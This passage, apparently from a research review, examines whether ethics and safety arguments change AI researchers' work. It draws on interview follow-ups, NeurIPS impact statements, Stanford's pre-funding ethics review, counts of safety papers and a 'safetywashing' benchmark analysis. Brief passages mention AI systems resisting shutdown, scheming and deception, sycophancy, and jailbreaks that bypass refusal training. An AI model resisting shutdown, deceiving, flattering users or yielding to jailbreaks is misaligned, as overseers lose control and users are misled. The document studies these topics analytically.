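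People often overestimate what they would do in a situation they have not faced, and resigning is a large sacrifice. There was a precedent, though, in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but this one came before Google's decision and gave ethical reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues treat the decision as a result of the protest. The employees changed which customer Google would serve on that project but did not ask it to stop developing computer vision, so the case concerns how a technique was used, not which technique researchers chose.

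### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented safety arguments to 97 AI researchers in interviews in February and March 2022, and later checked whether they had acted on the arguments. According to Gates's project page, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations.

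Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented two arguments and asked whether they were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, whatever their goals are. Researchers were divided on both. Some expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or thought testing would catch faults before release. Others replied that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. Before the interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

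Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. That response rate is unusually high, so missing answers could distort the follow-up's results much less than those of the large surveys.

| What interviewees reported | Number |
|---|---|
| During the interview: had changed their mind about something | 24 of 58 |
| During the interview: already worked on alignment | 3 of 55 |
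| During the interview: might be interested in working on it | 13 of 55 |
| Months later: the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 (51%) |
| Months later: it had caused a new action at work | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Gates usually avoided asking people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or unlikely to say yes, and was less likely to ask sceptics about working on alignment. The interview answers are therefore more favourable than the whole group's would have been. The two later questions do not have this problem.

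It is unclear what the 12 people did. Gates did not define "new action" and wrote that it was hard to know what counted as one. Several people who answered no mentioned projects or decisions when explaining why, so they seem to have thought the question was about their research. But Gates also suggested that a yes might mean getting a colleague involved, which would not have changed the respondent's own research. The 15% is best read as an upper limit on the share who changed a topic or method, and the true share could be zero.

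None of the 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. Expressing interest may be a polite way to end a conversation, while people who say no may be thinking about what they could really do. The result could also be chance. If the 13 potentially interested researchers had been as likely to act as everyone else, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that none did. The three who already worked on alignment had less reason to start anything new.

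People who called both arguments valid were no more likely to report a lasting effect or a new action than people who rejected them. But people who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, and nobody who said their mind was unchanged reported a new action.

### How far the follow-up can be trusted

The respondents were judging the cause of their own behaviour and reporting it to the person who had tried to persuade them, so some may have said yes out of friendliness. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, thought it mattered a great deal that the interviewer was friendly, knew the arguments and had signs of status. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, whatever the quality of the arguments. If Gates is right, the same arguments would probably have had less effect in a published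 paper.

The interview study had no control group, so nobody knows how many similar researchers started something new in those months without an interview. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the most obvious other cause can be ruled out. A stronger study would choose researchers at random, interview half of them and compare what both halves published over the next few years. Their papers would also show whether researchers who took a new action had pursued a new method or only had a conversation. Stanford's survey of researchers whose funding proposals had gone through ethics review comes somewhat closer, because it asked about particular projects.

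Even taken at face value, the answers show that far more people changed their beliefs than their work. About half of those who replied said their beliefs had changed in some lasting way, but 70 of the 82 said they had done nothing new at work. Still, each person had only one conversation of less than an hour. If even a few of the other 12 changed a project because of it, that would be a large effect for the time it took.

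Researchers' reasons for not acting are probably more reliable than their reports of acting, because researchers were under less pressure to give them. Those not interested in alignment said they had other priorities and skills, or were not the right people for it. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Almost all who might be interested said they needed to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Gates concluded that outreach should offer concrete problems close to researchers' current work, because they were asking whether they could add a project, not start again. This fits the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for researchers who move far from their earlier work.

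The form of the argument also matters. In a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 researchers who had published at conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces, usually by other machine learning researchers. The two lowest-rated pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were among the most direct about catastrophe. Participants often complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence. The sample was small, everyone saw the pieces in the same order, and liking an essay doesn't mean acting on it. But the preference for evidence matches what Gates heard from people who wanted to see the problem in current systems.

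Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to move into safety work, reported a much higher success rate. It held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said that their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But they had all agreed to talk to an organisation with that aim, so many were probably already moving into the field. An earlier Arkose evaluation gave a similar figure, 79%, but it was based on 86 people's predictions of how much the call would change their involvement, made just after they had received free help. Neither figure shows how many people took up safety research because of the calls.

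### Researchers who changed direction

Individual accounts cover fewer people than the surveys, but they can connect an argument to a particular decision. One of the best documented comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In his August 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had been wrong to ignore the harmful uses of his research and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.

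Bengio then changed his research as well as his opinions. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. He and his colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that such a system would be safer than agents, which plan and act to achieve goals.

His case does well on the four tests. The arguments about losing control came long before his change of direction, and he explained his reasons publicly as he made it. A commercial motive for avoiding agents in 2025 seems unlikely, since the leading companies were competing to build them.

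It is harder to judge how much Bengio sacrificed. He gave up time on the kind of research that had made him famous, but he was senior enough not to need another successful benchmark paper, and donors paid for the new organisation. Scientist AI also builds on his earlier work on probabilistic reasoning, so he found a safety project close to his existing skills, much as Gates's interviewees wanted to. The argument seems to have changed his goal more than his mathematical methods.

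The timing also suggests that the argument was not enough by itself, since he accepted it only after ChatGPT had convinced him that the danger might be near. Gates similarly found in 2022 that researchers who thought AGI would never arrive were rarely concerned about its risks. A capable new system can therefore help a safety argument persuade researchers by making one of its premises believable, though it also draws researchers towards building more systems like it.

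Joseph Redmon, who created the object-detection program YOLO, announced on Twitter in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. YOLO finds and labels objects in an image fast enough to work on live video. Redmon had ended a 2018 technical report on its third version with concerns about who would use such tools, including the military and companies that collect personal data.

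Redmon wrote about his concern two years before he announced that he had stopped, so his stated reason was not an afterthought. He also gave up a subject in which his work was extremely successful, a much clearer sacrifice than Bengio's. Private motives such as tiredness or other interests may have contributed. Still, this is strong evidence that an ethical argument changed one researcher's choice of topic. It had much less effect on the technique's development, and two months after his announcement other researchers released a fourth version of YOLO that was faster and more accurate than his.

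## Ethics statements and ethics review of research

Redmon acted on his own, but in the same month, February 2020, NeurIPS set out to make all its authors think about harm by requiring a broader impact statement in every paper. That spring, Stanford University began asking applicants for AI research grants a similar question, and it withheld the money until a panel had reviewed their answers. Both schemes reached researchers who might never have looked for a safety argument. Stanford's reached them earlier in their research, when they had only a proposal rather than a paper to submit.

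### The NeurIPS statement

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the rule worked. Authors had to discuss the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, good and bad. Those working on very theoretical topics could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers were supposed to check that the statement was adequate, but the organisers promised not to reject a paper because of its statement alone.

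A separate process dealt with more serious concerns. Reviewers could flag any paper, and a flagged paper went to a pool of ethics advisers if it also had strong technical reviews. Thirteen of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data sets.

Removing a data set can change a study's method, since the authors may have to train or test their model on other data. An ethical objection may therefore have altered the research in some of the seven conditionally accepted papers. The four rejections affected release more than method, because the authors had already done the work and could submit it elsewhere. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that outsiders could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used. The authors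 might have broken professional rules or relied on biased data, but the blog warned that a conference could also start rejecting papers for unwelcome questions or results.

For everyone else, the requirement meant writing a short section. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, received 50 replies to an online survey, about three-quarters of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from outside their team. More than 75% believed the statements had not affected the decisions on their papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements.

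The survey spread through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so its respondents were self-selected and the percentages are rough. Authors who believed nobody was paying attention had little reason to do more than the minimum, even if they were wrong. Most respondents who spent under an hour on their statement still had their papers accepted.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers in effect declined to give one. That share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. That paper covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of its authors worked mainly on those questions.

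Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit even without a word like "positive". But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and also found some that listed only benefits or denied that the work could do any harm.

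Even so, the rule changed what authors wrote. Of the 300 statements, 24% discussed bias or fairness and 19% discussed privacy. Birhane and colleagues had found that only 2% of highly cited papers from earlier years mentioned possible harm. The 300 statements came from ordinary accepted papers, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

There is much less reason to think that the rule changed the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements late, because the statements described the consequences of finished work. Many projects were well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement. By the timing test, a statement written that late cannot have influenced the method of its own paper. It might influence the authors' next project, but in 2021 it was too early to know whether it had.

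### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the 2021 chairs said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs introduced a checklist, mostly about good scientific practice, that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. They got one extra page for this and other new requirements, but they could use it for more results instead.

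Ethics review continued alongside the checklist. In its retrospective on the 2021 process, NeurIPS reported a small number of conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds. The following year it invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers and said their purpose was to inform authors, not to punish them. For 2023 NeurIPS published a full code of ethics. Reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 4.37% in 2022. These figures are not comparable with the 13 papers of 2020, which had already passed technical review. They also count papers that raised concerns, some of which may have been published with their methods unchanged.

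Organisers elsewhere had doubts about reviewing ethics so late. NAACL, a conference on language processing, ran an ethics review in 2021. Six conditionally accepted papers went ahead, and one paper was rejected. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, NAACL's program chairs called the review highly valuable but very difficult to carry out well. They wanted as much of it as possible to happen before submission, and thought a conference committee was the wrong group to ensure that research met ethical standards. The chairs of NAACL's ethics committee were more hopeful, and wrote that the conference's reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effect on society as routinely as its clarity.

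### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's scheme, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), moved the question to the beginning of a project. American universities already have review boards for research on people, like the one at Columbia that approved the hospital readmission study. But under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. And a study without human subjects can avoid review, whatever its results might be used for.

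Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process they designed with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards the grants:

1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains what the project's design will do about them.
2. HAI chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
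3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each of these proposals. The panel includes philosophers, historians and sociologists as well as computer scientists.
4. The panel either clears the project or asks the applicants to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI takes the final decision and releases the money.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the part about design, which requires applicants to say what they would do about the risk.

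In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten seed grants to respond. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned.

In some of these exchanges, researchers made commitments about how a system would work. One large project planned to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether they might replace teachers. The panel also worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those likely to stay anyway. The researchers agreed to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of students.

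Other projects changed less. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work knew that employers or governments might use them for surveillance. After a meeting and two written responses, the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. That might influence people who copy the technology, but it did not require the team to change the sensor.

### How many projects changed

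Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received responses from 23 of the projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their research design, including 67% of those the panel had asked to revise.

The published version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the first figure. That range is consistent with 15 out of 26 people, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. The 67% is even less certain, because the panel had asked only ten seed projects to revise. Together, the two percentages imply that just over half of those who did not have to revise also reported an influence. They had only written a statement and read the panel's comments, so the further rounds of discussion may have added little.

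The follow-up interviews, with 16 researchers from 15 projects, give a better idea of what "influenced" meant.

| Effect on the project's design | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name a change, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Might have changed, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Of the four who named a change, one had altered how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and possible misuse. Bernstein and colleagues call two of the four changes significant. In one, an engineer studying well-being in buildings said the panel's strong reaction had led the team to put privacy first. The new research question would be how to build such a system while protecting privacy, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed research question, though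 the engineer said only that the team "might flip our whole research approach".

The engineer's case is the clearest in the study, because the panel raised a specific objection before the change and the engineer named that objection as the reason. The change may have been one of topic as much as of method. Four people out of 16 is a more cautious estimate than 58%, but it could be too low, since six others had barely started their projects.

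### Early timing and control of money

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* website gives two reasons for tying the review to a grant. Projects can still change at that stage, and a condition on funding reaches every applicant, including those who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

The interviews offer some support for both. The researcher who had already collected the data thought that the panel's points might have changed the project if they had come earlier. Another said that their team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology because they did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Most NeurIPS authors also spent up to two hours on their statements. If that team was typical, Stanford's scheme had an advantage because researchers expected someone to read the statement and could still change their plans, rather than because they worked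 harder on it.

An earlier British experiment suggests that timing and money are not enough. Prunkl and colleagues recount that a public funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work in their grant applications. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. Stanford's panel provides roughly this kind of help to everyone.

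The NeurIPS and Stanford findings are also only partly comparable, because the surveys asked different questions. Abuhamad and Rheault asked how people had written their statements and what they thought of the rule, while the Stanford survey asked about effects on research design. Some NeurIPS authors might also have reported an influence on their research if asked. The Stanford applicants may not have been typical of researchers, since a few said they had chosen this grant programme because it included the review.

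The researchers interviewed also had reasons to be polite. The interview script included a notice that a report would go to the executive committee of HAI, their funder, and a promise not to name them. The review's creators also evaluated it, though they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. They acknowledge that they could not measure a change in the researchers' attitudes or habits because they had no record of them from before the review.

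Researchers who wanted to please the funder could more easily exaggerate in a vague answer, such as agreeing that the review had an influence, than in an account of a particular redesign. Five of the 16 interviewees still said that nothing had changed. The four concrete cases are therefore probably real, but there is more reason to doubt the 58%.

Requests for review when no money depends on it would be better evidence of persuasion. The Stanford Daily reported that the panel had received such requests from researchers outside the grant process. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) described another case, in which a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic and realised while writing its statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used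 the tool, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for help, which led the panel to write a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers clearly took the danger seriously, though the changes described concern oversight of the algorithm and not how it works.

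By the time of that submission, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up as a risk in 80% of its projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. It does not report how many projects changed their design, so the first-year survey and interviews remain the main evidence of the panel's influence.

### Objections to compulsory review

Many researchers saw the NeurIPS statement as a formality. One told Abuhamad and Rheault, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called it "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Others said that they weren't qualified to predict social effects, or that their theoretical work was too far from any application. Prunkl and colleagues thought that requiring such statements could do harm, by teaching people to see ethics as a box to tick or by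 falsely reassuring readers.

Supporters reply that NeurIPS gave the idea a poor trial. It offered little official guidance and few incentives to write a good statement, and it ended the requirement after a year. In the survey, 92% said that examples would have helped, and some supporters of the rule valued having to think the question through. These are reasonable excuses for weak statements, but better examples would not have changed when researchers wrote them.

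Stanford's review came early, but it still drew the same complaint. An engineer whose team had gone through several rounds told Bernstein and colleagues that the last round felt like "busy work", because the panel's questions were not going to change the design. They suggest replacing some of the written exchanges with conversations. They also report that every survey respondent was willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those not asked to revise would do so only if it was compulsory. None of the interviewees wanted a shorter statement than the usual page or so.

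A weakness of early review is that researchers can make promises to get funding and then forget them. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some people now treat approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work begins, and that reviewers should also look at research afterwards. The Stanford organisers planned something similar, using the annual reports that grant holders already write. These reports could also show whether the six interviewees who expected the review to influence their projects were right.

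Some of the engineers worried about the panel's power. One feared that funders would score proposals on social good as well as scientific merit, and another thought that a worrying subject was all the more reason to study it. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can seek funding elsewhere, but they recognise that this argument weakens as more funders adopt similar rules. According to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), a law passed by Congress directs the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals. The Stanford group recommended that the NSF ask all applicants about possible harm in the section of the form where they already describe their work's benefits to society.

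## The growth of safety and ethics as research topics

NeurIPS and Stanford asked researchers about harm whatever their topic. Some researchers also make safety or ethics their subject, and conference papers give a rough count of how many. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

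In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers, or 0.5% of the total. The number reached 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, but mainly because the conferences were growing. Their share stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed research on harms that already affect people, especially Black people. The counts only partly support this. Ethics kept its overall share, but its share at the machine learning and language conferences alone had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

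### Counting safety papers

Silva used language models to sort the papers because a keyword search would confuse different meanings of the same word. "Alignment", for instance, can mean matching up two images. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva instructed it to keep doubtful cases, which left 8,374 candidates for safety or ethics. A second DeepSeek model checked these and removed any that treated safety or ethics as a side issue. It kept 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates and 4,226 of the 5,202 ethics candidates.

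Silva then had Gemma 4, a Google model, repeat both steps on samples. The two sets of labels agreed for 98% of papers on the first step and 85% on the second. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 and 0.46. The second kappa is low partly because most candidates passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the study's authors also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both may sometimes have been wrong.

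Mistakes on this scale could change a single year's count, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise in share. The candidates from the first step show the same rise.

The definition of safety matters more. Silva counted research on aligning or interpreting highly capable systems, or on securing them against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on fooling a model with altered inputs therefore counts as safety research if the model handles language, but as reliability research if it only recognises images. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have entered the safety count while doing much the same kind of work. Some of the growth probably comes from such cases.

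Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes most work on robustness and explanation. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 keywords and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove irrelevant results. That left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 with keywords from both lists. They therefore found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, over a period in which Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers.

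Silva compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers. They matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those they called safety. Silva's rules classified most of the other papers they called safety as reliability or general machine learning. Any statement about how much safety research exists therefore depends heavily on the definition used. Roytburg and Miller's collection also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, so it is a poor check on the last part of the rise.

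### What the safety papers study

Silva assigned each safety paper one main topic. The table lists the largest topics and the four most closely related to the catastrophes that dominate public debate.

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
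| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting altered inputs) | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception by models | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting what a disobedient model could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
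| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The top three topics make up 72% of the papers, and the last four add up to 28 papers, or 1.3%. These figures probably understate the interest in catastrophic risk, because Silva left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conferences' tracks for new data sets and benchmarks, where tests for dangerous capabilities may well appear. Interpretability research can also be used to detect a dangerous model. Even so, most researchers who took up safety did not choose the problems that its best-known advocates talk about most.

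The mix of safety research also changed between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal reasoners would behave, fell from 18% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are unstable because there were only 34 safety papers that year. Agent foundations had about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so it did not shrink, but it accounted for almost none of the growth in safety research.

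### Why the rise came after 2023

The best-known arguments for AI safety appeared long before the rise in safety papers. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned the worries into five technical problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward without doing the task as intended. These arguments came early enough that they could have contributed to the rise, but years after they appeared, safety was still 0.5% of papers.

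The share rose by one percentage point between 2020 and 2023, and then by about 2.5 points in each of the next two years. Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, grew in a similar pattern. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found few from before 2020, modest growth from 2021 to 2023 and a sharp increase from 2024.

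One explanation is that persuasion takes time. Most researchers surveyed before ChatGPT already wanted more safety research, so many may have agreed with the arguments before they or their colleagues acted on them. Gates's interviewees had also said they wanted specific research questions and examples from existing systems, and chat models provided both.

But much of this work could have followed from the same models even without earlier safety arguments. Once millions of people were using chatbots, anyone could look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The share of attacks that succeed is a convenient score for other researchers to try to improve on. Security researchers attack most kinds of popular software and would probably have attacked chatbots too. Silva also connects the growth in red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards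 to the release of chat models.

The reasons stated in the papers give little support to the view that safety arguments persuaded researchers to work on safety. Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts name no harm. This is only weak evidence against persuasion, because abstracts are short and an author may take the danger for granted.

Most of these researchers also didn't visibly give anything up to work on safety. About 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics, while around 1% study people. Someone who already worked on language models could keep the same models and software and submit to the same conferences. The work fits what reviewers reward, so there is no visible sacrifice here to suggest that safety arguments persuaded these researchers.

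Scalable oversight more plausibly exists because of a safety argument. It prepares for AI systems whose work people can't judge, and it had little immediate use when the idea appeared. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observed that it had become popular with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They saw limited interest from other AI researchers. Papers on oversight and the 28 papers on catastrophic risks together make up only about 6% of safety papers.

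### Money for safety research

Funding for safety has grown quickly, but most of the increase came after the rise in papers had begun. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

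Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose grants aim to reduce extinction risk from AI, increased its giving from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Manifund also estimated that the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025, and expected it to give $250 million in 2026. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its 2026 grants, and its programme also covers biological defence and young people's use of AI.

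Government and company programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per project (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One research group can draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI's supporters in 2025, for example, included philanthropies and an industry-backed fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

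Funding from 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain the papers published in 2024. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The number of safety papers rose eightfold over those years, while this fund's giving hardly changed. Money could still have contributed, because other funders may have grown earlier and these figures leave out what companies spend on their own safety researchers.

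Funding is likely to have more influence on papers over the next few years. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If mathematicians change topic because of the institute, safety arguments will have influenced them indirectly, by persuading the funder. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for spending faster also include rapid progress in AI and the revenue of AI companies, so new products seem to have influenced funders as well as researchers.

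The products therefore explain the timing of the rise better than persuasion or money does. The older arguments probably helped by supplying research problems and convincing funders, but only a small part of the published work clearly depends on those arguments.

### Capability research under a safety label

Ren and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is whether work called safety research makes systems safer or just more capable. They use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. To see where this could happen, they collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score per model:

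capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one test, rescaled so that all tests have the same average and spread. The weights w capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

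| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
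| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded the same about around half the benchmarks they examined. A company can raise its score on these benchmarks simply by training a larger model.

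How closely a single property correlates with accuracy can depend on how it is measured. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because correct answers also improve the score. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways the safety label can spread, but do not measure how often any of them happens. People may assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies may want good publicity, and researchers may describe their work as safety to win grants. Researchers have presumably become more tempted to relabel their grant applications as the money available has grown.

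Differences in safety training can't fully explain the correlation. The most capable models tend to receive the most safety training, which could produce a correlation even if a benchmark measures something distinct from capability. But Ren and colleagues also found correlations of 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench among base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

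A benchmark can also be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If researchers compare two training techniques on the same model, differences in general capability matter much less. Ren and colleagues accept this but think the practice breaks down once a benchmark becomes popular. Their summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, adds that correlations change over time and that TruthfulQA was less correlated with capability among weaker models. The figures in the table come from models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

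Later studies suggest that safety is partly distinct from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label did not. If the safety benchmarks all measured capability, their rankings should have agreed too.

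A good score on a safety benchmark may mean very little. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model has to judge whether a recorded series of actions was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The link with capability also depended on the measure. A score that counted both missed unsafe actions and false alarms had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, while one that counted only false alarms had a correlation of 0.16.

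The relabelling charge therefore applies to some parts of Silva's count more than others. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks. The charge applies little to red-teaming, since more capable models were not generally better at resisting jailbreaks. It applies most to alignment training and scalable oversight, which together make up about 23% of safety papers. Some of those papers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, which is hard to describe as ordinary capability work, but others teach them to give answers that users prefer, which a company would want anyway.

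## Interpretable models instead of black boxes

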